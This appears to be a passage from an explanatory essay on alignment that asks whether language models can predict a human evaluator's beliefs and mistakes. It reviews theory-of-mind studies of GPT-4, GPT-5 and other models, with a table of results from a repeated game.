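Mistakes in the simulated evaluator distort the values the system learns. Suppose that, in the example with three programs, a language model predicts whether the evaluator noticed each vulnerability. If it wrongly predicts that she noticed the one in B, the system again learns a weight of −2.5. If it wrongly predicts that she missed the one in C, the system treats all three scores as scores for safe programs. It then estimates that validity is worth only 1.33 and learns nothing about vulnerabilities.

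A stand-in has to answer as a person would, including when the situation changes slightly. A model can match people's answers in the original situation and still fail to match them after a small change.

*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested both with late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The models' scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the test design is still useful. It described 20 situations in which a person watches a robot, and asked the models whether she would find the robot's behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or obfuscatory (hiding the robot's goal). A robot could use such answers to check a plan before carrying it out, so its designers wouldn't have to collect labels from people as the rover's designers did.

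The researchers also put the questions to 100 people, 20 for each of five settings. People gave the answer the researchers considered correct about 70% of the time overall, but only 44% of the time for explicability. In three of the five settings, most people disagreed with the researchers about whether the behaviour was explicable. Since the model was supposed to predict how people would see the robot, people's answers are arguably a better standard than the researchers'. A model that always gave the "correct" answer would have mispredicted most people's judgments of explicability in those three settings.

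GPT-4 seemed to answer more like people than like the answer key. Verma and colleagues compared the sets of answers using a statistical test in which 0 means identical distributions. The result was 0.04 for GPT-4 and people, and 0.3 for GPT-4 and the key. But this test compares only the overall mix of answers, so GPT-4 could have matched people's mix while disagreeing with them about many of the situations.

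The researchers then changed the situations in ways that should be easy to handle. In one, the robot wore a label such as "Not a Legible Agent" that the observer couldn't read. The label should make no difference, but GPT-4 did worse on all four types of behaviour. In another, the observer could not see the robot acting, so the correct answer was "Can't say", which the researchers allowed. GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 situations. It also switched between "yes" and "no" when the researchers asked the same question ten times, though some switching was to be expected because they used the setting that makes its output most random.

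People did better, but Verma and colleagues tested them in only one situation. Twenty people watched a video of a Fetch robot that picks up a block and steps towards one of two locations. 90% called the movement legible, and 85% still did when the robot had an unreadable label. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% chose "Can't say" and 25% chose "No", which is a defensible answer if they couldn't see the movement. A version of GPT-4 that processes images answered that it couldn't see the robot acting, but still got the question about legibility wrong.

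Verma and colleagues' results support the conclusion that a robot could not have relied on the two language models they tested as stand-ins. This is narrower than their own conclusion that language models have no theory of mind.

### Second-order beliefs in newer models

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, could act on beliefs about beliefs. In one scene, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" If only the listener knows that the handle is broken, this is a request, and the listener should explain the problem. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can still be opened. Lombardi and Lenci varied what the characters knew across 200 simulations, and in some they told the model what each character knew about the other's knowledge. The model often chose actions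 that did not fit these beliefs.

Larger and newer models do much better on direct questions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a test in which one character has a false belief, a second character knows the truth, and the model must say what the second thinks the first believes. The researchers randomised the order of the clauses so that a model could not pass by repeating the last one. Models trained only to predict text failed at every size. Among models also trained to follow instructions, those with 3 billion parameters or fewer scored near chance (50%), and those with 7 billion or more passed. The most advanced models were right every time.

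The researchers repeated the test with a different story, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97%, and GPT-4o and two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters made no mistakes. This is good evidence that the models keep the ability when the story changes, which Verma and colleagues' results gave reason to doubt.

But other changes still cause failures. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) lists 14 scores for each model on modified versions of standard tests. A Claude model got ten perfect scores and four zeros. GPT-5, set to reason at length, got eight perfect scores, three scores of one half and three zeros. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the task as a classic false-belief test. High scores on familiar tests may therefore come partly from recognising the test, which would not help a model predict an evaluator's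 beliefs about a program it has never seen.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models and 251 people with repeated games instead of stories. In one game, the player was an employee who could work or shirk, and the opponent was an employer who could inspect or not. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect, so players benefited from considering how it would react to their choices. The table shows the average points per round. Some models also played with a prompt that made them predict the employer's choice first.

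| Model | Ordinary prompt | Predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | – |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did about as well as people, while the others did significantly worse. The prompt helped all three models that received it, but Gemini's predictions were worse than guessing, so its improvement can't have come from predicting accurately. Groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from being harder to predict. A model can therefore play better without knowing more about what its opponent believes.

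In a second game, based on rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how deeply it reasoned to suit its opponent and did better than people. That doesn't obviously make it a good stand-in for a human reviewer, since a model that notices more than people do will also miss fewer vulnerabilities. To interpret a reviewer's scores, the model has to predict that reviewer's particular mistakes, and none of these studies measured whether it can. A direct test would give reviewers programs with known vulnerabilities and check whether a language model had predicted which ones they would miss.
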